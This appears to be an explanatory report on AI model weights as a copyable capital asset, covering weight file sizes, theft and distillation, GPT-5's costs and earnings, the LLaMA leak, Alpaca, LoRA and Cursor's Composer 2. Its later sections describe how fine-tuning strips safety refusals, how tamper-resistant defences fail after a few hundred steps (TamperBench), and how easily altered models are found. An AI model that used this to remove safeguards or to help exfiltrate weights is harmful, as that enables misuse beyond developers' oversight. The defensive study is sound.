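# Frontier model weights as a copyable capital asset: fine-tuning, distillation, custody and export licensing

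## What model weights are and how they can be copied

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers set during training. Together with the model's code, they determine its outputs. A frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, can have trillions of weights. A developer such as OpenAI or Google spends hundreds of millions of dollars to produce a good set. The finished weights are computer files, and anyone who can read those files can use an ordinary copy command to make a duplicate that works exactly as well as the original.

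Films and commercial software are also expensive to make and cheap to copy, and their owners have dealt with piracy for decades. Weights differ from films in two ways. Whoever holds them can train them further to change what the model does, and someone who never holds them can still imitate part of the model by collecting its answers. Who has the files, on whose machines and under which country's law, therefore concerns security engineers and export-control officials as well as the companies.

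### How training produces the files

Today's models are networks of simple processing nodes arranged in layers. Each connection between two nodes has a strength, called a weight. A node multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. In a language model, text enters the first layer as numbers, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

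The weights start out as random numbers, so the model's first predictions are useless. During pre-training, the developer feeds in text from across the internet, and an algorithm measures the error, L, in the model's prediction of what comes next. For each weight w, the algorithm calculates how L would change if w changed slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The new value of w is w − η(∂L/∂w), where η sets the size of the step. The algorithm repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, including worked examples, human ratings of the model's answers, and mathematics and coding problems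 that a program can check.

Engineers do not choose the values of individual weights, so a rival who understands how such models work still cannot write the numbers down. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, points out in its study of weight security that someone who cannot take the weights can reproduce them only by assembling the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements again. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

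Running a finished model to produce outputs is called inference, and it does not change the weights. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how a server usually loads the weights into the memory of its accelerators (the chips that do the arithmetic) once, at start-up, and then only reads them each time the model computes. The server holds each user's text and the intermediate results separately from the weights, so it can use the same set of files to answer millions of requests from different customers. The developer copies that set to every cluster of machines from which it sells the service.

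### How large the files are

The size of a weight file is the number of weights, or parameters, multiplied by the space each one takes. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. Engineers can shrink the file by rounding each weight to a coarser scale, which is called quantization. Storing each weight in 4 bits allows only 16 distinct values but reduces the same model to 0.5 terabytes.

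Two terabytes of weights are 16 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit line carries 10 billion bits a second, so it can send them in 1,600 seconds, or just under 27 minutes. The 4-bit version takes 400 seconds. Real transfers are somewhat slower because the line also carries addressing and error-checking data and other people's traffic.

The rule holds for published models when their precision is known. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 30 billion parameters, at 56.9 gibibytes in 16-bit form and 29.0 in 8-bit form (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte). Parameter count alone is a poor guide to size because developers now mix several precisions within one model, as Yuan, Xi and Liu (2026) explain in *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control*. The table takes its figures for GLM-5.3, DeepSeek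 V4 Pro and Kimi K3 from their paper. The K2-Horizon figure comes from that model family's technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), and the Kimi-K2.5 figure comes from a hardware comparison, *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026). The last two columns are simple arithmetic.

| Model | Parameters | Size of weights | Bytes per parameter | Time over a 10-gigabit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon (largest) | 375 billion | 758 GB | 2.0 | 10 minutes |
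| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 756 GB | 1.0 | 10 minutes |
| Kimi-K2.5, 4-bit build | 1 trillion | 622 GB | 0.6 | 8 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 893 GB | 0.5 | 12 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 0.6 | 21 minutes |

GLM-5.3 has twice as many parameters as the largest K2-Horizon but takes up the same amount of storage. The 4-bit build of Kimi-K2.5 is about a quarter larger than the 0.5 terabytes given by multiplying its parameter count by 4 bits. Such files usually include scaling factors for turning the rounded numbers back into usable ones, and often keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Too much rounding can also make a model's output worse. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* rates the only build of Kimi-K2.5 small enough for a 256 GB desktop machine as unusable for writing code.

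RAND treats the large size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, because terabytes of outgoing data are easier to notice than a short document. An engineer could memorize a model's architecture, the plan of its layers and connections. Size helps the defender only if someone monitors or restricts the outgoing connection. On an unrestricted connection, it delays the theft by less than half an hour.

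### Taking the files, retraining them, imitating the model

What an outsider can copy depends first on what the developer releases. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers send requests through an app or, from their own software, through an application programming interface (API). Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Many people call such models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers who release weights hold back the training data and code, and some attach restrictive licences. K2-Horizon is an exception. Its developers published 21.6 terabytes of training data, the code for each step and 380 intermediate checkpoints (sets of weights saved during training) for its six models. A reader with enough computing power could in principle use these to rebuild the models from scratch.

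Someone who copies the weight files gets the model's full capabilities and can run it without the developer's monitoring. Moving weights without authorisation out of the place that holds them is called exfiltration. RAND lists only two other things the taker needs: the architecture, which an expert might infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power for inference, which RAND estimated to cost under half a cent per thousand tokens for a model of GPT-4's generation. Serving software such as vLLM is free to download. The taker does not get the training data, the training code or the staff who made the model, and so has no direct means of building its successor.

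How much computing power someone needs to run a copied model depends on how many people the copy will serve. *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) reports running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on a single Apple computer with 128 GB of memory, by reading the parts that did not fit from the solid-state drive as they were needed for each token. In one configuration a token took 1.87 seconds, so a 500-token answer would take about a quarter of an hour. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes doing something similar with a model of about 750 billion parameters on a laptop with 24 GB. One person willing to wait could use a copy this way. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* reports an ordinary conversational speed, 17 tokens a second, for a compressed Kimi-K2.5 on hardware that rents for roughly $30 an hour. A commercial service needs far more computing power, because its accelerators must hold working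 data for every conversation in progress as well as the weights. Yuan and colleagues warn that having enough memory for the weights does not determine how many requests a system can handle, or how long those requests can be.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; its references suggest the models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both statements can be true if a leak by someone who received the files legitimately does not count as theft, but that distinction does not affect who can use the copy afterwards.

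Retraining starts from weights that the copier already has, usually from a lawful download. The copier fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on new examples. The new weights keep most of the original's abilities, but the model behaves differently. It may handle a minority language better, draft legal documents or stop refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning requires examples of the wanted behaviour, people who know how to do it and a fraction of the computing power used to train the original. Some developers also sell fine-tuning of closed models through an API, which lets customers decide how the model changes without giving them the new weights.

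A model can also be imitated without access to its weight files. In distillation, the copier collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar ones. The student keeps its own architecture and is usually smaller, and its weights reproduce part of what the teacher does, mainly on the kinds of task that the collected outputs cover. Unlike theft, distillation requires the copier to already have a capable student model, along with the chips, staff and prompts to train it, but access is much easier to get because a customer's account can supply the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because a teacher must exist first, but that it can spread advanced capabilities even from closed models.

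### A good that many can use at once

A capital asset is something that people make and then use over a long period to make other things. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the 2025 rules that statistical offices use to measure national economies, requires a fixed asset to be used in production for more than a year, and it groups artificial intelligence with software as an intellectual property product. Model weights fit the description if they stay in use that long. *AI and the Economy* (2026) places AI in the same category but distinguishes it from machinery by its high fixed cost of development and low cost of replication.

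The economist Paul Romer defined terms for goods of this kind in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and non-rival if one person's use in no way limits another's. It is excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. A sandwich is rival and excludable, while basic scientific research is neither. Software is non-rival, and its owner can make it excludable through law, encryption or copy protection.

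Like other software, model weights can be copied to a second data centre without taking anything from the first. The chips that run them are different, because an accelerator busy with one customer's request has less capacity for the next. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, therefore describe a trained model as non-rival but limited by the computing capacity behind it. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) describes the same limit as a congestion point, below which an additional user does not affect the others. Customers get slow answers and usage caps because chips are scarce. A thief who runs copied weights on his own chips neither slows the owner's service nor removes the owner's copy, so the owner may not notice the theft.

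Romer's argument about replication shows why this makes exclusion so valuable. Write output as F(A, X), where A is the non-rival input and X stands for all the rival ones. Here A is the weights, and X is the chips, the electricity and the operating staff. A developer who wants to answer twice as many requests doubles X and goes on using the same A:

F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)

Nobody has to train the model a second time. If several firms hold the same weights and compete on price, each pays only to run the model, so the price of an answer falls towards the cost of chips and power, and no revenue remains to repay the training. A firm that funds the training itself has to charge more than it costs to serve one more request. It can keep doing so only if it at least partly prevents others from using the weights. Some developers deliberately give up that control. *Beyond Private or Public* treats openness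 as a strategic choice that a firm keeps revising as its stocks of data, algorithms and computing power change.

Unlike a physical object, a weight file can be in many people's possession at once. A developer can exclude others only while nobody else has a usable copy, so exclusion depends on custody, meaning control over where every usable copy is stored and who or what can read it. Contracts and export controls can add penalties, but only for people a court or agency can reach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes trained weights as "excludable until leaked". *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning in proposing a way for groups of strangers to train and run a model together. It argues that excludability disappears as soon as one participant can assemble the full set of weights, so the scheme aims to ensure that no participant ever can.

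Model weights are hard to secure when the model is in daily use. Jain and colleagues note that training tends to take place on a few tightly managed clusters, while for inference developers spread copies across rented accelerators in other companies' data centres. Even perfect control of every copy would not prevent distillation, because developers sell the model's answers, which can be used to train another model. Zhang and Zhang call the asset only partially excludable for this reason, and name theft and distillation as the ways it leaks.

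### Why nobody can call a copy back

A weight file can run without the developer's permission on a machine with no internet connection, so the developer cannot disable a copy and often cannot find out that it exists. After a public release, hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a real obstacle for casual users. But anyone who has already downloaded the model keeps it and can post it elsewhere. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an assessment of open-weight AI and its regulation, also starts from the premise that released weights cannot be recalled. RAND concludes that once a model is public, securing any particular copy has no further value.

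The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once by changing the files on its own servers. After the weights are released or leaked, the developer can't recall the copies or force a fix on them. It can publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it, and someone who prefers the flaw will keep the old one.

To help trace copies, developers can embed a distinctive pattern in the weights before releasing them, and researchers are developing tests of whether one model was derived from another by fine-tuning or distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, making such marks survive later modification is still an open problem. Even a mark that survived would only identify the copy and would not stop its holder from running it.

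## GPT-5 as a capital asset: cost, earnings and working life

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and replaced it as its leading model about four months later, on 11 December. Outsiders can rarely compare what a set of weights cost with what it earned, because AI companies report their finances for the whole firm, not for each model. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates both figures for GPT-5, mainly from press reports. It was written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI and has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper tests a claim by the heads of those two companies, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, that each model earns back its own development cost and that the companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next, more expensive one.

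### What GPT-5 earned and what it cost

Sevilla and colleagues could not separate GPT-5's revenue from that of OpenAI's other products, so they counted everything the company sold during GPT-5's four-month tenure, including older models such as GPT-4o. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July 2025 and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. If it grew exponentially between those points, it averaged about $1.5 billion a month during GPT-5's tenure, or about $6 billion in total.

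They based the running cost on a report that OpenAI kept 33% of its 2025 revenue after paying for inference, which implies $8.8 billion of inference spending over the year. They assigned this spending to GPT-5's months in proportion to revenue and added some networking and server costs, which gave a little over $4 billion for free and paying users together. Gross profit, meaning revenue minus the direct cost of serving users, was about $2 billion, or 30% of revenue (90% confidence interval: 25% to 45%). Staff, marketing, offices and lawyers used up roughly all of it.

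GPT-5's development cost depends on which research spending is counted. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's research and development for 2025 at $15 billion, but found no clean way to decide how much of it belonged to GPT-5. They counted everything the company spent on research between the release of its earlier model o3 in April and the release of GPT-5 in August, around $5 billion. On these figures, GPT-5 made $0.5 billion of gross profit a month and earned back about 40% of its development cost in the four months before OpenAI replaced it. Earning back the full cost would have taken ten months.

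The $5 billion is far more than the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4, partly because the industry has grown and partly because a developer pays for many experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's yearly spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. The $5 billion may be too high, because some of that research went into later models, or too low, because it leaves out the work on earlier reasoning models that GPT-5 probably drew on.

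Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Research and development cost $19.18 billion, well above the estimate, and the cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, somewhat below the estimate for inference. With these figures, the same calculation gives about $6.7 billion in development costs and $2.6 billion in gross profit, so GPT-5 recovers 38% of its development cost, almost the same share as before. The true share may be lower, because the accounts also include $5.73 billion for sales and marketing, and Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI counted the cost of serving free users there.

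Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion serving customers. It kept 85% of its revenue after serving costs, up from 12% a year earlier. Counting free use of its models, which the $2.38 billion leaves out, would lower that share to no less than about 81%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June, after paying for that quarter's research. It still lost $693 million over the six months.

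The margin determines how much research a model's revenue can pay for. If a developer keeps a fraction g of its revenue after inference, each dollar it spends on inference leaves g/(1 − g) dollars for everything else. GPT-5's 30% leaves 43 cents, and Anthropic's 85% leaves more than five dollars. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* gives the example of a 50% margin, where the profit from the half of a company's chips that serves customers can pay for the half that does research. That profit is no longer enough if the company wants three times as many chips next year. On this view, the losses come from how fast the companies are growing, and GPT-5's failure to repay its cost is weak evidence of what a model would earn in a slower market.

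### How a model loses value without wearing out

GPT-5's weights work as well today as they did in August 2025, but Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure" because customers leave when something better appears. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, gives a rough idea of how soon a better model appears. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and release dates, and the last column counts the days until a higher-scoring model came out.

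| Model | Developer | Released | Score | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 49 |

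GPT-5.5 Pro followed on 23 April with a score of 159.4. The margins of error are wide enough that neighbouring models could swap places, so the exact number of days each model led means little. But none of GPT-5's successors in the table held the lead for two months.

Sevilla and colleagues also did a calculation that counted GPT-5.2 as part of the same asset. By the end of February 2026, the two models together had earned about $4 billion in gross profit and had cost more than $7 billion to develop. They thought three more months might be enough to recover the rest, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 the day before they revised the article.

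A closed model also loses value when a free one catches up. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI's index. An earlier edition put the lag at three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different index and finds that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, updated in October 2026, gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for working out furniture assembly from photographs. The essay *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that the lag is almost twice as long as the public tests indicate. If the same correction applies to Epoch's index, the average lag is nearly eight months.

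Customers do not always need the best model, and when several are good enough, they choose on price. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* describes a small Qwen model that matches Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on selected tests and costs $0.10 per million input tokens instead of $3.00. Across the market, the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Developers also undercut their own older models. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, without hurting its margins. Cheaper chips help the owner of old weights keep up with falling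 prices, but a newer model may need less computation per answer.

Earnings seem to fall more slowly than rankings. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors' models, though he mentions seasonal effects as another possible cause. Revenue still rose 45% in three months. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months, whereas customers' switching costs do not fade in the same way. A business that has built its software around one company's models will not switch each time the rankings change.

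### What a stolen copy is worth

A stolen copy of GPT-5 is worth its advantage over the open-weight models a thief could download for free, not the $5 billion OpenAI spent developing it. That advantage lasts only until the free models catch up. The thief also needs chips to run the copy, and even Anthropic, which has enormous contracts for computing power, says in its filing that it cannot meet demand.

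A simple formula puts these limits together:

V = L × K × (r − 1)

Here V is the thief's profit, L the months of lead over the best open-weight model, K the amount he can spend on inference each month, and r his revenue per dollar of that spending. The formula assumes that he would have earned nothing from the open-weight model, because competition keeps the price of its answers close to cost.

GPT-5 brought in $6 billion on $4 billion of inference, so r, the ratio of revenue to inference cost, is 1.5. A thief with a four-month lead and $10 million a month to spend on inference would make 4 × $10 million × 0.5, or $20 million. A thief with the same files who could spend $1 billion a month, as OpenAI did, would make $2 billion.

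The result is sensitive to r. Anthropic's figures for early 2026 give an r of 6.8, which would raise the small thief's profit from $20 million to about $230 million. That estimate is probably far too high, because Anthropic's customers pay partly for reliability, support and a supplier they can sue, so a seller of stolen answers would have to offer a steep discount. The calculation also assumes that the thief steals the weights on the day of release and runs them immediately. He would gain extra months by stealing them before release, but if he stole them four months after it, L and the profit would both be zero.

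None of this covers a thief who wants to use the model himself. An intelligence agency might steal weights to find flaws in other countries' software, a task where open models lag further behind and a single success could be worth more than any sales. A rival developer could study the weights or use the model's outputs to improve its next model. These uses also need computing power, but their value isn't limited by market revenue.

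### Whether weights count as capital

Companies generally record the cost of training their own models as an expense rather than an asset. American accounting rules usually require them to charge research and development to the year they spend the money. OpenAI's accounts list all $19.18 billion of its research and development spending among the costs of 2025. That includes $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, which Zitron believes was most likely the cost of training. Anthropic also puts its training costs under research and development, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that buys chips, by contrast, records them as an asset and spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them.

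A developer records the cost of training a model as an expense, so its reported profit is lower while it trains the model and higher once the model is earning. A theft of the weights would not force the developer to write down their training cost, because that cost was never on the balance sheet. The United Nations' rules for national statistics instead count AI as a fixed asset if producers use it for more than a year.

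Model weights can stay in use for more than a year, as that definition requires, even if they lose most of their commercial advantage within a few months. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and was still offering it when GPT-5 came out fifteen months later. GPT-5's four months at the frontier therefore don't by themselves rule it out as a capital asset.

A more serious objection is that weights earn nothing by themselves. They need chips and staff to run them, and the developer needs fresh data and more research to produce a successor before customers leave. PitchBook's analysis attributes much of Anthropic's lasting advantage to its integration with customers' businesses, which nobody can copy from a weight file. Weights can still count as capital, since a lathe also needs electricity and an operator. But their dependence on these other inputs suggests that a developer's durable asset is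 its ability to keep producing models, and that each set of weights is closer to a short-lived tool.

Old weights can remain useful after a new model is released, because a developer can continue training them instead of starting again. GPT-5.1 appears to have extended GPT-5's life in this way, but it is unclear whether GPT-5.2 did. Sevilla and colleagues treated GPT-5's life as ending when GPT-5.2 was released, because the new model had a later knowledge cutoff and reportedly a new architecture, both of which suggest that OpenAI started from different weights. If so, OpenAI mostly carried over its researchers' experience, which a thief with the old weights would not have had. Other companies can also prolong a model's life by building products on its weights, but only if they can obtain them, and the original developer may earn nothing from those products.

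## Released weights and repeated fine-tuning: LLaMA and its successors

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to researchers, and a week later anyone could download it. The model came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and *Runaway LLaMA* reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks compared. Researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could request the weights under a licence that ruled out commercial use, and Meta decided each request individually.

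On 3 March, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. Meta had already sent copies to outsiders, so the leak did not require breaking into its machines. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which each person who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop, a security news site, found several such links and a request on Meta's GitHub page to add one there. At 2 bytes per parameter, the largest model takes up 130 GB, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in under two minutes.

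In a copyright notice to GitHub dated 20 March, Meta (2023) alleged that most or all of the copies made from one project infringed its rights, and GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero posted a similar request and asked both sides to explain themselves in public. These requests made LLaMA harder to find on well-known sites but did not affect the copies on people's own computers.

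In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They argued that Meta should have expected the files to spread. They asked how many researchers it had approved, whether it had considered offering access through an API instead, and what it had done to track the files and limit the damage. An API would have let Meta cut off a user who broke the rules, which it could not do once the user had the files.

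### Alpaca and the price of a new version

Ten days after the leak, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University published Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and suitable answers. LLaMA had learned to continue a piece of text, and these examples taught it to do what a user asked. In a preliminary evaluation on single requests, Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's commercial models.

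Alpaca cost less than $600 to produce. Futurism reported that under $500 went on OpenAI's API, which supplied the examples, and under $100 on the training itself. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the training took three hours on eight A100 accelerators. Most of the money bought another model's answers to train on, so Alpaca was a case of distillation as well as fine-tuning.

The $600 covered only the last step, adapting a model that Meta had already trained. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who worked on Alpaca, said that much of its performance came from LLaMA, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). Alpaca did not depend on the leak, since Meta had meant LLaMA for academic researchers. But once the weights had leaked and Stanford had published its code, anyone with a copy of LLaMA could repeat the work without asking Meta.

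Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which developed Alpaca, restricted it to academic research for three reasons: LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to build competing models, and the team had not designed adequate safety measures (Stanford CRFM, 2023). Stanford later switched off its public demo, partly because of hosting costs. By then, a version called Alpaca-LoRA had its own demo on Hugging Face. Its makers said the model could run on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer that sold for $55 with 4 GB of memory, enough to hold 7 billion weights at 4 bits each (3.5 GB).

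### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning continues the pre-training procedure on new examples and allows every weight to change. It produces a second set of weights as large as the first. Training takes far more memory than inference because the chips must hold the slope of the error, ∂L/∂w, for every weight. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, also keeps two running averages for each weight.

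Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small addition to them. The weights between two layers form a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, written W. LoRA replaces it with

W' = W + BA

Here B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Multiplied together, they give a matrix of the same shape as W. The width of B, which equals the height of A, is called the rank, and the trainer chooses it. For a W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and a rank of 16, the sizes are:

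- W: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 weights, which stay fixed
- B: 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 weights
- A: 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 weights

The algorithm therefore trains 262,144 numbers instead of 67.1 million, about 0.4% as many, and needs slopes and running averages only for those. B usually starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the original.

BA cannot represent every possible change to W, because A reduces each input to 16 numbers and B computes the whole correction from them. A correction this limited is often enough to teach a model a tone, a format or a narrow task. A trainer who wants to add a large body of new knowledge may need a higher rank or full fine-tuning.

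When training ends, the trainer can add BA to W once and get an ordinary set of weights that runs at the original speed, or keep B and A in a separate file, called an adapter, so that many adaptations can share one base. Suppose a company wants 100 specialised versions of a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 GB at 16 bits. Full fine-tuning would produce 100 sets of weights totalling 14,000 GB. If the 0.4% ratio holds across the whole model, each adapter takes up about 0.55 GB, and the base plus all 100 adapters needs 195 GB. A server can keep one copy of W in memory and apply a different B and A to each customer's requests.

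An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. Once that base is public, making a new version takes only a set of examples and a short training run, and people can share the adapter as a small file. The original developer pays once to train the base model, and everyone can then build on it, including people making versions the developer would have refused to make.

### Composer 2: a closed product on open weights

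Cursor, an American code-editor company, launched its coding model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from another company's weights. The next day the Chinese developer Moonshot AI congratulated Cursor and said it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's statement, preserved in Willison (2026), adds that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that the connection emerged after Moonshot employees examined Composer 2, and quotes Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger calling the omission "a miss". Cursor's own *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later named Kimi K2.5 as the base.

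Cursor retrained all 1.04 trillion parameters instead of using a small adapter. It trained the model first on a large dataset of mostly code, then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to good solutions. The table compares Composer 2 with its base, using the scores in Cursor's report.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own score | Composer 2 |
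|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work and does not publish. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software faults in several programming languages, Composer 2 scores less than a point higher than Moonshot reported for the base model. The retraining seems to have helped much more with the work Cursor's customers do than with some other programming. Cursor sold Composer 2 for $0.50 per million input tokens, a tenth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

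According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on Composer 2.5's predecessor came from its base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. By that figure, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) says that Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 files, and puts Cursor's share of the computing power at 85%, nearly six times the base's.

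This is far more training than Alpaca's three hours, and it stretches the usual meaning of fine-tuning as a cheap final step. Cursor gave the figures in response to criticism that it had hidden its use of Moonshot's model. They count only the computing power used to train the model itself. As GPT-5's costs showed, a developer also spends heavily on experiments before it knows how to train the final model, and Cursor got the benefit of Moonshot's experiments when it downloaded the weights. The quarter therefore probably understates what the base was worth.

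Cursor trained Composer 2 in one cluster and ran copies in the United States and Europe, which needed the new weights after every training step. Each step changed the weights so little that the difference compressed to a few gigabytes, and each site rebuilt the full model from the chain of differences. This bears on how well file size protects a model, because someone who already has one version can receive a slightly newer one without a transfer of terabytes. The difference between Composer 2 and the original Kimi K2.5, however, would presumably be much larger than that of a single step.

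Cursor later stopped relying on Moonshot's files. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that by June 2026 the company, which SpaceX had recently acquired, was training a model from scratch using ten to twenty times the computing power used for its earlier ones. In the meantime, open weights had given it a competitive product to sell. Moonshot could not have withdrawn the files, but it had ways to get credit and a commercial agreement because Cursor is an identifiable company with customers and a reputation. Meta never had those options against anonymous 4chan users.

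### Why safeguards do not survive retraining

During post-training, a developer usually teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, so further training can weaken it. The developer of a closed model can also filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it does all of this on its own servers, so these protections don't come with downloaded weights.

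LLaMA had few refusals for fine-tuning to remove. The senators' letter describes a request for a note that pretends to be from someone's son and asks for money. ChatGPT refused to write it, but LLaMA complied. Later open-weight models usually refuse such requests when released, and researchers have tried to make those refusals last through further fine-tuning.

One approach is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer prepares the weights so that later fine-tuning does not easily bring the harmful behaviour back. Researchers measure the resistance in training steps, where one step is a single update of the weights from a batch of examples. According to *TamperBench* (2026), papers that propose defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best of them held for only several hundred when other researchers attacked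 them.

Several hundred steps is not much training. A single pass through Alpaca's 52,000 examples, in batches of 128, takes about 400 steps, and Alpaca's entire training run cost less than $100. The same number of steps costs much more on a model with a trillion parameters. Still, a defence that fails after several hundred steps would stop a casual user but hardly delay a funded group.

*TamperBench* suggests that the gap exists partly because the field had no common way of testing. It offers a standard set of nine attacks and applies them to 21 open-weight models, some with built-in defences. It also covers ordinary fine-tuning without harmful intent, because that can weaken safeguards too. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may need to test again whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

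A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data before pre-training, so that the model never learns it and fine-tuning has less to uncover. The protection depends on how much the filter catches, and someone who already has the missing material can train the model on it or include it in a prompt. Filtering therefore seems best suited to knowledge that is hard to find. It is much harder to apply to programming, where repairing a security flaw takes largely the same skill as exploiting it.

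Someone who wants a model without safeguards often doesn't have to do any training, because altered models are easy to obtain. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 listings on Hugging Face under a common name for models whose refusals have been removed. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells AI security, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version. The count doesn't measure how many people use these models or what for, and one model can appear in many listings.

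### The 2026 dispute over open weights

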